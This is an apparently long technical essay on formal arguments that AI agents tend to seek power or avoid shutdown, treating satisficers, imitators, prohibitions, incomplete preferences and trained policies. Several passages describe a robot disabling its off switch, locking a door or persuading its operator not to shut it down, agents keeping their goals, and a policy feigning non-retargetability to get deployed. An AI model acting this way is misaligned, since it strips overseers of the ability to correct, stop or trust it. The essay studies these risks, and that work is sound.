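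Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds. Sia then has eleven plans, since she can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or play in all of them. Only one plan avoids roulette, so if she picks a plan at random, she plays in the first round with probability 10/11. She then survives only 47% of the time. If she instead tosses a coin in each round to decide whether to play, she survives about 86% of the time.

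Most plans in the corridor begin with a safe move, but most plans here begin with a dangerous one. Gallow concludes that a tendency to choose options that allow more choices later is not the same as a tendency towards self-preservation.

### Two reasons to end up in the larger set

Another of Gallow's examples shows that an agent can keep its options open for two reasons. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes and she must take the last one if she reaches it.

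Gallow considers two ways of making a series of decisions. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Nine of the ten plans involve waiting on the first day, so if each plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia waits with probability 9/10. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later, then compares today's prize with what it would get by waiting. Sia predicts that she will later take the best of the remaining nine prizes. Today's prize has a one in ten chance of beating all nine, so she again waits with probability 9/10.

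The resolute agent waits because more of the plans involve waiting, while the sophisticated agent waits because it expects to choose well later. Gallow warns that these two effects can differ in size, though they are equal for an optimiser in this game.

Choosing a whole plan and choosing step by step give different results once Sia stops optimising. If she draws a whole plan at random, she still waits with probability 9/10, since the number of plans is the same. If she instead optimises today but knows that she will toss a coin on every later day, waiting is worth only a weighted average of the remaining prizes. Today's prize is as likely to be above that average as below it, so she waits half the time and no longer has a tendency to wait.

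### What a larger menu is worth

We can see how much the second reason depends on the decision rule by calculating the value of a menu of m options to an agent that will choose from it later. Each option's utility is again an independent random number between 0 and 1.

An optimiser gets the highest of the m utilities. All m are below x with probability xᵐ, which gives an average for the highest of

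$$\int_0^1 (1-x^m)\,dx=\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

A random chooser gets 1/2 on average, however many options there are.

For a satisficer, suppose that it draws at random among the acceptable options, or among all of them if none is acceptable. No option reaches the threshold with probability tᵐ, and the agent then gets t/2 on average. Otherwise it gets an option somewhere between t and 1, with an average of (1 + t)/2. Together these give

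$$(1-t^m)\,\frac{1+t}{2}+t^m\,\frac{t}{2}=\frac{1+t}{2}-\frac{t^m}{2}.$$

| Who chooses later | 1 option | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Satisficer, t = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Satisficer, t = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random chooser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimiser | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

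A satisficer with a low threshold gains almost nothing from options beyond the second. A satisficer with a very high threshold also gains little from a larger menu, because it usually finds nothing acceptable and picks at random. With t = 0.99, a menu of ten is worth 0.54. A larger menu is worth less if a minimiser will later choose from it.

The optimiser's row is the formula for power applied to a menu of certain outcomes. Turner and colleagues also define a version of power for agents that don't choose optimally, which replaces the best policy with the one the agent would use. In their example with the two nearly undiscoverable actions, the agent gets better at using an environment that doesn't change. When it acts at random, its power at the starting state is 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the five final states, and would be 5/6 if it could reach all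 five.

Small mistakes don't change which of two states gives an agent more power, as long as the gap is large enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers agents whose policies always come within some amount ε of the best possible value. Such an agent's power in a state is at most ε below an optimiser's. So if an optimiser's power is more than ε greater in one state than in another, the nearly optimal agent also has more power in the first state.

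The same reasoning applies to the average shortfalls in the table. For an optimiser, ten options are worth 0.41 more than one. The satisficer with t = 0.2 falls 0.31 short of the optimiser on the menu of ten, so it still gains 0.10. The random chooser falls 0.41 short and gains nothing.

Even an optimiser may not want more options if considering them reduces its payoff. Gallow points out that a larger menu takes more deliberation and that it isn't irrational to prefer a curated list. If an optimiser had to examine every option on its menu and lost 0.01 in value for each one, it would do best with nine options, for a net value of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. A menu of 100 would have a slightly negative net value.

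### Satisficing one step at a time

Suppose a satisficer has to choose between two branches, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a choice of ten. It checks whether each branch contains an acceptable outcome. If only one does, it takes that branch. If both or neither do, it picks one at random, with equal probability.

The larger branch contains an acceptable outcome with probability 1 − t¹⁰, and the smaller one with probability 1 − t. The coin is fair, so the agent takes the larger branch with probability

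$$\frac12+\frac{(1-t^{10})-(1-t)}{2}=\frac{1+t-t^{10}}{2}.$$

A satisficer that chooses step by step takes the larger branch about 85% of the time at t = 0.8 and 60% at t = 0.2. An optimiser takes it 91% of the time, as does a satisficer with either threshold that draws from all the acceptable outcomes at once. The step-by-step figure is lower at t = 0.2 because both branches usually contain an acceptable outcome, and the agent then treats them the same even if one has ten such outcomes and the other has one.

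Counting the goals that favour each branch gives a very different impression. A goal makes the agent more likely to take the single outcome only if that outcome is acceptable and none of the other ten are. At t = 0.8, about 33 times as many randomly drawn goals favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. At t = 0.2 the ratio is more than two million to one, although the agent takes the larger branch less often. The ratio rises because about 80% of the goals are now ties, which the count leaves out, and hardly any of the remaining goals favour the single outcome.

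This rule also fails the five-step test. If both branches are acceptable, the agent takes the single outcome with probability 1/2. If we swap the single outcome's utility with that of an outcome on the larger branch, the agent reaches that other outcome with probability at most 1/2, and less if the larger branch has other acceptable outcomes. The rule is still multiply retargetable, because whenever the single outcome is the only acceptable one, swapping its utility with that of any of the other ten sends the agent to the larger branch.

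### Preference for flexibility

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), an economics paper, models a person who first chooses a menu of options and later picks one item from it. The paper assumes that a menu is always at least as good as any of its subsets. It also allows two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone, which would make no sense if the person already knew which item they would want.

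Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, give the example of someone who doesn't know whether they will prefer salad or steak for dinner. Suppose the two preferences are equally likely, and the dish the person turns out to want is worth 10 and the other 0. A restaurant that serves only one dish is worth 5 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10.

Kreps's formula for the value of a menu M, as the economist Sadowski presents it, is

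$$V(M)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\,\max_{x\in M}u_s(x),$$

where s stands for a possible future taste, μ(s) for its weight, and u_s for the person's utility function if they have that taste. The maximum in the formula means that the person will pick the best item once they know their taste. If they will instead pick at random, we have to replace the maximum with an average. The restaurant with both dishes is then worth 5, no more than the others. If it adds a third dish that is worth 0 to this person whatever their mood, its value falls to 3.3, so Kreps's assumption about subsets no longer holds.

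The formula for power is also an average of maximums, but Kreps averages over tastes the *agent* is unsure about, whereas Turner and colleagues average over goals an *observer* is unsure about. A Pac-Man who knows he wants the cherry gains nothing from having the apple available too, so he has no preference for flexibility. He still goes right, as do most optimisers with other goals. An agent can therefore show the tendency without valuing options as such.

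Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the assumption about later choices explicit. He values each branch of a decision tree by the best outcome lottery the agent could obtain there, and assumes the agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising. He proves that if one branch offers every lottery a second branch does and at least one more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the first. The agent may even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach that branch.

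The proof depends on an optimiser being able to ignore options it doesn't want. If one branch offers an outcome worth 0.6 and the other offers a choice between that outcome and one worth 0.2, an optimiser is indifferent between the branches. An agent that expects to pick at random would get only 0.4 on average from the second branch, so it prefers the first.

### Agents that expect to choose badly

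If an agent will choose poorly later, whether it keeps its options open now depends on whether it expects to choose poorly. A *naive* agent makes the best plan it can and assumes it will follow that plan, while a *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will actually do.

In the two-branch example, an agent might know all eleven utilities and optimise at the fork, but draw at random if it reaches the menu of ten. A naive agent expects to pick the best of the ten. It takes the larger branch 91% of the time, as would an agent that optimised at both steps, but its average utility is only 0.54, compared with 0.92 for that agent. It therefore hardly benefits from keeping its options open. A sophisticated agent compares the single outcome with the average of the other ten, so it takes the larger branch half the time and gets 0.63 on average.

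The sophisticated agent has a reason to keep an extra option only if having it raises the expected utility of what it will later pick. This depends on how it will choose:

- An optimiser never loses by keeping an extra option, provided that keeping it is free.
- A random chooser gains only if the extra option is better than the average of the others.
- A satisficer that already has an acceptable option gains only if the extra one is better than the average of its acceptable options. An unacceptable extra option makes no difference.
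- A minimiser never gains.

This matters even when a later self is only slightly unreliable, because small errors add up over a long plan. Suppose the agent's favourite outcome, worth 1, lies at the far end of the corridor, the death at the first step is worth 0.5, and all the other deaths are worth 0. If the agent makes the first safe move, it has nine more to make. If it expects to get each of them wrong 5% of the time, it will get through with probability 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, so it should carry on. If it expects to go wrong 10% of the time, the probability is only 0.39, and it does better to take the 0.5 at once. It switches at an error rate of about 7.4%.

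An agent can also expect its later self to be competent but have a different goal. If the new goal is unrelated to the old one, the later self's choice is effectively random by the old standard, so a menu of any size is worth 1/2. Keeping options open is therefore useful only if the agent also expects to keep its goal, or something close to it. Gallow finds a tendency to preserve goals for much the same reason. In his example, Sia can keep her desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that makes her choose *a*. Because she may also care about the change itself, *a* with changed desires can have a different utility from *a* with her current ones. She compares that outcome with the better of the two available if she keeps her desires. If the three utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

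Extra information can cause a similar problem. Tarsney notes that free information never makes things worse for an agent that will keep maximising, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't received it. This is closely related to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. But Gallow describes a case in which a sophisticated Sia gives up paperclips to stay ignorant. A perfect predictor has studied her program and has already given her 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would hand over one at the second stage. At the first stage, she can give up 90 to avoid being told the prediction.

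Gallow assumes that Sia takes the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. If she knows the prediction, she will refuse to hand over the paperclip, since handing it over can't change what she has already received. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she gets nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, she will hand the paperclip over, because that is a sign she received the 100. She therefore gives up the 90, hands over one more and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia would give up nothing at the first stage, hand over one paperclip at the second and end up with 99.

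Gallow adds that an agent able to bind its future self to a choice behaves just like a resolute one. This ability would also restore the tendency to take the larger branch in the choice between one outcome and ten. An agent that would otherwise draw at random from the ten could decide at the fork which it will take and bind itself to that. It would then take the larger branch 91% of the time, as an optimiser does.

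## Agents that use neither optimisation nor a score-based rule

Nearly all the agents discussed so far compare their options by expected utility, even if they do it badly or only one step at a time. But an agent can also follow a habit, copy what people do, refuse certain acts outright, or have preferences that don't fit any utility function. The counting theorem applies only if the agent has a goal that we can relabel, so for each of these agents we have to check whether it has such a goal and whether relabelling it changes its choice.

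### Habits and lookup tables

Turner and Tadepalli call the rule that always chooses A "stubborn". More generally, if an agent acts from a fixed habit, its probability of choosing each outcome doesn't depend on its goal. Relabelling the goal therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged, and step 5 of the test requires only that the agent be at least as likely to choose each fruit as to choose death.

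| Death | Cherry | Apple | Passes step 5 | Goals favouring B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 and 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | No | 6 and 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Yes | 6 and 0 |

The agent in the middle row fails because death is more likely than the apple, yet it survives 95% of the time under every goal. It still meets Turner and Tadepalli's definition of retargetability, but only trivially, because the definition restricts only goals that favour A and here there are none. The agent survives out of habit, so changing its goal cannot redirect it.

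A habit can also be tied to an action instead of a result. A Pac-Man who always goes right stays alive only while the ghost is on the left. If the ghost and the fruits swap sides, he dies every time, whereas an optimiser that sees the change goes left under four of the six goals.

A lookup table can depend on the goal. If someone wrote down what an optimiser does under each of the six goals, an agent that looked up its moves in that table would pass the test just as the optimiser does. Whether an agent with a lookup table passes depends on how the entries change when we relabel the goal.

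### Why failing the test doesn't settle the matter

Retargetability is sufficient for the tendency but not necessary. A lookup table can show this exactly. Suppose that Pac-Man's table sends him to his death under the goals (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5), with utilities in the order death, cherry, apple, and to a fruit under the other four. Four goals favour B and two favour A, the same as for an optimiser. To prove this ratio from Theorem 3.6, we would need two relabellings that each turn both fatal goals into harmless ones without ever producing the same goal. Only the three swaps make both goals harmless:

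| Swap | (10, 5, 0) becomes | (0, 10, 5) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Death and cherry | (5, 10, 0) | (10, 0, 5) |
| Death and apple | (0, 5, 10) | (5, 10, 0) |
| Cherry and apple | (10, 0, 5) | (0, 5, 10) |

Any two rows have a goal in common, so no pair of swaps works. With a single swap, the theorem guarantees only that B has at least as many goals as A. The true count is twice that minimum, but only because of how the table happens to be filled in.

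### Imitation

An imitator learns from a record of what people did. It may never receive a utility function, and it would not use one if it did, so Turner describes imitation as not retargetable by a utility function.

We could relabel the demonstrations themselves. Suppose 90% of the recorded players chose death and 5% chose each fruit. Swapping death with either fruit throughout the record makes the imitator choose that fruit 90% of the time. The orbit has three members, two of which favour B, so the imitator passes the test in this sense. But the result is of little use, because it gives the two hypothetical records the same weight as the actual one, and the actual record is enough to predict what the imitator will do.

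An agent that imitates people may well keep its options open because the people it learned from did. Suppose a delivery robot learns from 100 couriers, 95 of whom recharge their vehicle after every job because they don't know how far away the next one will be. The robot then recharges after 95% of its jobs. It doesn't need a goal that recharging would serve, or any idea of why the couriers did it.

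Imitation can even turn a tendency that holds for most goals into one that holds for all of them. If the recorded Pac-Man players were optimisers with goals spread evenly over the six, two-thirds of them went right. An agent that copies their frequencies goes right with probability 2/3 whatever goal we assign to it, so all six goals favour B. Imitation can also have the opposite effect. An agent that imitates people who stop work whenever a supervisor asks will usually stop too, as long as it recognises the situation as similar.

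Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. They give a simple argument for this and rebut six arguments against it, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Such a subroutine could have its own decision rule, and if it chose by expected utility, the theorem could apply to its choices even though the whole system was trained to copy people. Selecting among an imitator's outputs by score, as a quantilizer does, also reintroduces a goal.

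### Rules that forbid certain acts

A rule such as "never disable the off switch" only forbids certain actions, so the agent needs another rule for choosing among the permitted options. If it chooses by optimising, it has a utility function that we can relabel, and we can run the test on the permitted options alone.

| Forbidden | Goals favouring B | Goals favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
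| The cherry | 3 | 3 |
| Both fruits | 0 | 6 |
| Death | 6 | 0 |

An agent that is forbidden to take the cherry fails step 5 on the full list of options, because it won't take the cherry however high its utility. Whether the tendency still holds depends on which options remain once the cherry is removed.

Forbidding outcomes one at a time has little effect when B is large. If A contains one outcome and B contains 100, an optimiser chooses from B under 100/101 of the goals, or 99%. If we forbid 90 of the outcomes in B, it still chooses from B under 10/11 of the goals, or 91%. We would have to forbid 99 outcomes to reduce the share to one half.

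Forbidding an act can do much more, because many outcomes may depend on it. If a robot can reach those 100 outcomes only by disabling its off switch, forbidding that rules out all 100. But if it can also lock the door to the room with the switch, or talk its operator out of pressing it, it can still reach them all. If these alternatives have no added drawbacks, the prohibition doesn't change how often an optimiser avoids shutdown.

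An agent's behaviour also depends on whether the prohibition is a filter on its options or a penalty in its utility function. With a penalty, the agent is still an ordinary optimiser with an unusual goal. Suppose a robot expects a faulty update to make it disable its switch twice next week, and it can block the update only by disabling the switch once today. If each violation lowers its utility by 1,000 units and nothing else is at stake, it disables the switch today, since one violation is better than two. A robot that removes forbidden acts from its list before comparing the rest leaves the switch alone today, whatever happens next week.

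A prohibition can also favour survival. A nursing robot that must never leave a patient unattended can't accept a shutdown during its shift, even if none of its goals require it to stay on.

### Incomplete preferences

A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) describes another possibility, which he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function fits these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar.

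We can relabel an agent's preferences even if they have gaps. Suppose that Pac-Man prefers one outcome to one other and has gaps everywhere else. He picks uniformly at random among the available outcomes that are not worse than another available one. There are six such preferences. In two of them he prefers a fruit to death, so he rules out death and survives. In the other four he rules out one fruit and is equally likely to choose death or the remaining fruit. Two preferences therefore favour B, none favour A and four are ties, just as for the satisficer with a threshold of 3. The average probability of death is again 1/3. Incompleteness alone does not remove the tendency, because relabelling the outcomes relabels these gaps too.

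To remove it, we have to tie the gaps to particular outcomes. Thornley has also proposed agents that have no preferences between trajectories of different lengths, and shutdown shortens a trajectory. In the Pac-Man game, let death be a short trajectory and the two fruits longer ones of equal length. Pac-Man can then compare the two fruits, but he can't compare either with death. Under every goal he rules out the worse fruit, leaving death and the better fruit. If he tosses a coin between them, all six goals are ties and he dies half the time.

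This agent fails step 5. It chooses death with probability 1/2 even when death has the lowest utility, but it never chooses the cherry when the cherry has that utility. Because of the gap, whether the agent survives depends on how it breaks ties, not on its goal. If it always took the longer trajectory when it had no preference, it would survive under all six goals.

With lotteries, we also have to say how the agent handles changes in the probability of shutdown. One possible rule is to reject an option if another is better at some length and no worse at any. Suppose a robot that leaves its off switch alone has an even chance of being shut down early. It earns 3 coins if it is shut down early and 10 if it isn't. Blocking the switch costs one coin and cuts the chance of early shutdown to 1 in 10.

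| | Coins if shut down early | Coins otherwise | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Blocks the switch | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

An agent that maximises expected coins blocks the switch. The agent with gaps compares 3 coins with 2 and 10 with 9, finds blocking worse at both lengths, and leaves the switch alone. But if blocking also brought in two coins, it would compare 3 with 4 and 10 with 11, and would block the switch. Under this rule the agent won't give up coins just to survive, but it may still resist shutdown as a side effect of pursuing something else it wants.

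### Turner's ways out, and what they cost

Turner has listed several ways to make the theorem fail to apply:

- Know enough about the goal to rule out most of its power-seeking versions in advance. He thinks this is risky, because much of the difficulty of alignment is that people don't know the consequences of the objectives they specify.
- Use a decision rule with a built-in bias towards A, such as imitation.
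- Hope that the environment lacks the necessary symmetries. They often fail to hold exactly, but he doubts that a little irregular randomness would stop agents from trying to stay alive.
- Describe the task in a framework that the theorems don't cover, such as one with infinitely many states.
- Find an account of agency that makes alignment simple and natural.
- Avoid acting through policies at all. His example is "microscope AI", in which people study what a trained model has learned instead of letting it act.

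Hoping for asymmetry or changing the framework removes the proof but may not change the behaviour. A built-in bias does change the behaviour, but it makes the agent less flexible. Turner observes that processes that are easy to redirect will often be more valuable economically, because people can use them for more tasks. An imitator, by contrast, may be unable to do a backflip if its demonstrator can't. Turner and Tadepalli consider rules that we can redirect among immediate actions, but not among final outcomes, to be less worrying but also less practically useful. Turner adds that we may not want to escape the tendency to seek power completely, since we probably want capable agents that gain power on our behalf.

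How much utility an agent loses to a bias depends on where the valuable outcomes lie. Suppose there are 100 outcomes with independent random utilities between 0 and 1, and 10 of them are in A. An optimiser confined to A still picks the best of those 10, and by the earlier formula it gets 10/11 ≈ 0.91 on average, compared with 100/101 ≈ 0.99 for an optimiser with the full list. On these assumptions the bias loses only about 0.08. But if the designers want something that only B contains, such as a cure that takes years of work and a lot of equipment, the confined agent is useless to them.

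### Would such agents become expected-utility maximisers?

One objection to all these designs is that they wouldn't last. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to repair any preferences that others could exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a similar view in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, citing results he calls coherence theorems. He allows that a machine intelligence might still make circular choices when avoiding them is too hard to compute. But humans wouldn't be able to spot these choices either, so it may make sense to treat the machine as if its preferences were coherent.

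Thornley objects that no theorem implies that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent acts like a maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about losses. The complete class theorem is about inferior strategies, but it assumes complete preferences. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooks completeness in his version.

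The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which try to show that an agent that violates an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the person choosing between the egg and the album can either take the egg with a dollar or go on to a second choice between the album and the egg alone. She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. If she tosses a coin at each step, she ends up with the egg alone a quarter of the time, although she could have had the dollar as well.

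Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, if she goes on to the second choice, she must take the album. He argues that the policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can predict her later choices.

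The policy makes her choice depend on the past as well as on the available options. Tarsney's result about agents with random goals doesn't cover her, because his agents rank branches without regard to what they chose before. He calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts that the threat of sure losses justifies it.

One critic replied that an agent with a single gap is almost indistinguishable from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have many gaps and then behave quite differently. He also accepted that someone who builds the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may well end up with something close to a maximiser. He was mainly arguing against the claim that agents that don't start out as maximisers will later become maximisers.

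Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour, but he rejects the wider argument for other reasons. One concerns continuity, the axiom that rules out refusing every gamble that risks some bad outcome, however small the risk. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of that outcome, which is odd but isn't a guaranteed loss. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, likewise finds compelling money pumps for the other three axioms but not for continuity.

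Bales also doubts that removing every exploitable preference is worth the effort. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in ruthless markets. Like Bostrom, he thinks a weakness matters little if nobody is likely to exploit it. An agent could put the effort of removing it into understanding the stock market, for example. A fraudster could also still exploit an agent with perfectly coherent preferences by lying to it.

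Bales gives a further reason why an AI system might not correct its preferences in its successors. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A successor without this cycle has to lose one of the preferences. If the successor prefers X to Z instead, it may pay to exchange Z for X, which the original system would regard as paying to get something worse. Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that pressure to perform well will push advanced systems towards expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

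Even full coherence wouldn't restore the tendency. Bales points out that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. A Pac-Man who always goes left acts as if death had the highest utility, and nobody can money-pump him. Coherence arguments concern one set of preferences at a time, whereas the orbit count compares what an agent would do under many goals. If an imitator or an agent that acts from habit became a maximiser, its behaviour would depend on which utility function it ended up with, and these arguments give no reason to think the six goals in Pac-Man's orbit are equally likely.

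A more direct reason to expect developers to replace imitators is that planners are more useful for some jobs. If no person can demonstrate a job, a developer may replace an imitator with a planner, even if nobody has ever exploited the imitator. The developer would then be choosing the planner because it is easy to redirect, which is the property the theorem requires.

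## Trained systems, whose decision rule is not known

Developers choose a reward and a training method for a large neural network, but they don't write its decision rule. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it does well. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers whether the network optimises, satisfices or acts from habit, so we can't work out p(X | u) by inspecting them.

We can instead apply the test to the training process. Let p(X | u) be the probability that training with reward function u produces a policy that ends up in X. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. The question is then whether changing the reward changes what the trained policy does.

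### Turner's criterion for training

Turner considers a training procedure that takes a reward function u and some settings, such as the network's random starting values. Write f(X | u) for the probability that the resulting policy ends up in X, averaged over the settings and over chance events during training. Suppose that B contains n copies of A and that every relabelling of a reward under consideration is also under consideration. His criterion requires, for every reward u and each of the n relabellings,

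$$f(A\mid u)\le f(\varphi_iA\mid\varphi_iu).$$

If this holds, at least n times as many rewards in each orbit train policies that favour B as train policies that favour A.

For example, suppose we train a simulated robot to move as far as possible along the x-axis. If we reward distance along the y-axis instead, training should produce a robot that goes equally far in that direction. The inequality allows training to work better after the change, but not worse.

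This is only the left-hand inequality of step 5 in the five-step test. If every trained policy ends up in either A or B, that inequality is enough because, as with quantilizers, two separate copies can't both have a probability above 1/2.

If training can also fail, the single inequality isn't enough to guarantee a two-to-one split. Suppose that under the Pac-Man rewards (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), training produces a policy that goes to the ghost with probability 0.4 and otherwise gets stuck against a wall. Under the other three rewards, it produces a policy that reaches each fruit with probability 0.4 and otherwise gets stuck. Every swap satisfies Turner's inequality, but the rewards split three to three. The right-hand inequality of step 5 rules this case out.

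Turner points out that the criterion needs less symmetry in the environment than the theorems about optimal policies do. If the environment is symmetric for the first 50 steps and training never goes beyond them, a later asymmetry can't affect the result. People can also partly test the criterion by training a system in simulation on a range of rewards and checking whether its behaviour follows the reward. If it doesn't, any tendency to keep options open must come from something other than the retargetability of training. He adds that a capable policy might pretend not to be retargetable so that people would be more willing to deploy it.

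### Q-learning with three actions

Turner works through a case small enough to calculate exactly. In each of 100 attempts, a learner takes one of three actions. Up leads to candy, Right to chocolate and Down to a hug. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value. All the estimates start at −100, and the result of each attempt replaces the old estimate for the action taken. During training, the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it tries one of the other two at random. After training, the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate.

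Suppose the hug has a reward of 1 and the other outcomes have a reward of 0. With probability 2/3, the learner starts with one of the wrong actions. It gets 0, which is better than −100, so it keeps taking that action except when it explores. Each of the other 99 attempts has a chance of ε/2 of leading it to try Down. The probability that it never does is therefore

$$\frac23\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{99}.$$

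If it never tries Down, it is equally likely to finish with Up or Right. Set A contains only the hug, and set B contains the candy and the chocolate. The table covers the three rewards that give 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others.

| Exploration rate ε | Policy takes the rewarded action | Policy takes each other action | Rewards favouring B and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 2 and 1 |
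| 0.01 | 59.4% | 20.3% | 2 and 1 |
| 0.001 | 36.6% | 31.7% | 3 and 0 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3 and 0 |

The criterion holds in every row, because moving the reward from the hug to another outcome moves the probabilities with it. The trained policy is almost always optimal at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0 it repeats whatever the learner tried first. The average probability of the hug over the three rewards is again 1/3 in every row.

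Turner then breaks the symmetry by supposing that there are a trillion actions, with two leading to chocolate and the rest divided equally between candy and hugs. The learner's chance of finding the chocolate in 100 attempts is at most about two in ten billion. Rewarding chocolate therefore can't have the effect that rewarding hugs did, and the criterion fails.

The count of rewards that favour B hardly reflects this failure. When only chocolate has a reward, the learner finishes with candy or a hug about equally often, and the tiny chance of chocolate makes B slightly more likely. At ε = 0.1, two of the three rewards therefore still favour B, but the chocolate reward does so by less than one part in a billion.

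With unlimited training, the learner would eventually find the chocolate and become optimal. Turner and Tadepalli expect, but don't prove, that a training procedure that converges on a rule with the tendency will usually show the tendency after a finite amount of training. But in this example, at ε = 0.1, the learner would need about five trillion attempts, on average, to try one of the two chocolate actions.

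### What training could reach in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five possible first moves. They begin with a learner much like the one above, which makes 100 attempts at the first move. Set A contains only the move down the ladder, and set B contains the other four. They prove that the learner finds the best move with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, treat this as approximately 1, and conclude that at least four times as many rewards favour B as favour A. The approximation is reasonable at ε = 0.1, where the bound is 92%. At ε = 0.01 the bound is only 22%, which is too low to support that step of the proof.

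They then ask whether the player leaves the first room. Suppose an optimiser's reward depends only on the screen after 1,000 steps. They prove that the ratio of rewards that favour leaving to rewards that favour staying is at least n, where n is the number of screens it can reach only by leaving divided by the number of other screens, rounded down. They don't count the screens, but they argue informally that the ratio is very large because leaving makes many more rooms, scores and collections of items possible.

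Few designers would assign a separate reward to every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards that give a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key. They prove that if all item values are positive, the rewards under which an optimiser favours leaving that room outnumber those under which it favours staying by at least three to one.

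Their argument about actual learning algorithms is less formal. Suppose a learner can explore the first room, which has a key, and three more rooms, where there is a sword. They argue that it stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. But they also list "a sword and a key" among the collections this learner can finish with. If both items have positive value, having both is better than having only the key, so an optimiser would leave even without the swap.

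At the other extreme, DQN, a 2015 algorithm that replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network, scored zero on this game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. The other items lie outside the first room, and the player needs a key to get out, so DQN never received a reward for any item. Changing what the items were worth would not have changed its training, so no reward of this kind can redirect it out of the room. DQN therefore always chooses A, because it never learned that B was possible.

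This is a good argument, but Turner and Tadepalli didn't test it by retraining DQN with other item values. DQN's final score of zero also doesn't quite prove that it never touched the key while exploring. A different kind of reward might have got it out of the room. Designers often add small rewards along the way to guide a learner to distant places, and here they could have rewarded each step towards the key.

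Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021, explores much better than DQN because it remembers how to get back to places it has reached. Turner and Tadepalli think it would "probably" also explore well when rewarded for items, which would make it more retargetable than DQN. They didn't test this.

They also speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. In 2022 they thought the only reason reinforcement-learning agents were not dangerous was that the agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. Turner illustrates the expected change with Minecraft. Suppose we reward an agent for being in one particular area of a huge map. Whichever area we choose, a weak learner will wander around near the start, while a capable one will usually begin by taming a horse and finding the Nether, a region where each block travelled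 counts for eight in the ordinary world. The theorems don't formally cover Minecraft, but people could test the prediction that the tendency grows with competence.

### Goals that fit the training data

Turner's criterion compares rewards that designers might have used. In practice, designers use one reward and check that the system behaves well in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked what such a system will do in a new situation.

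"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, an agent is trained to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

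Now suppose the agent is in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else. Krakovna and Kramar make these assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and acts optimally for it.
- Training has picked this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
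- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.
- The discount rate γ is high enough.

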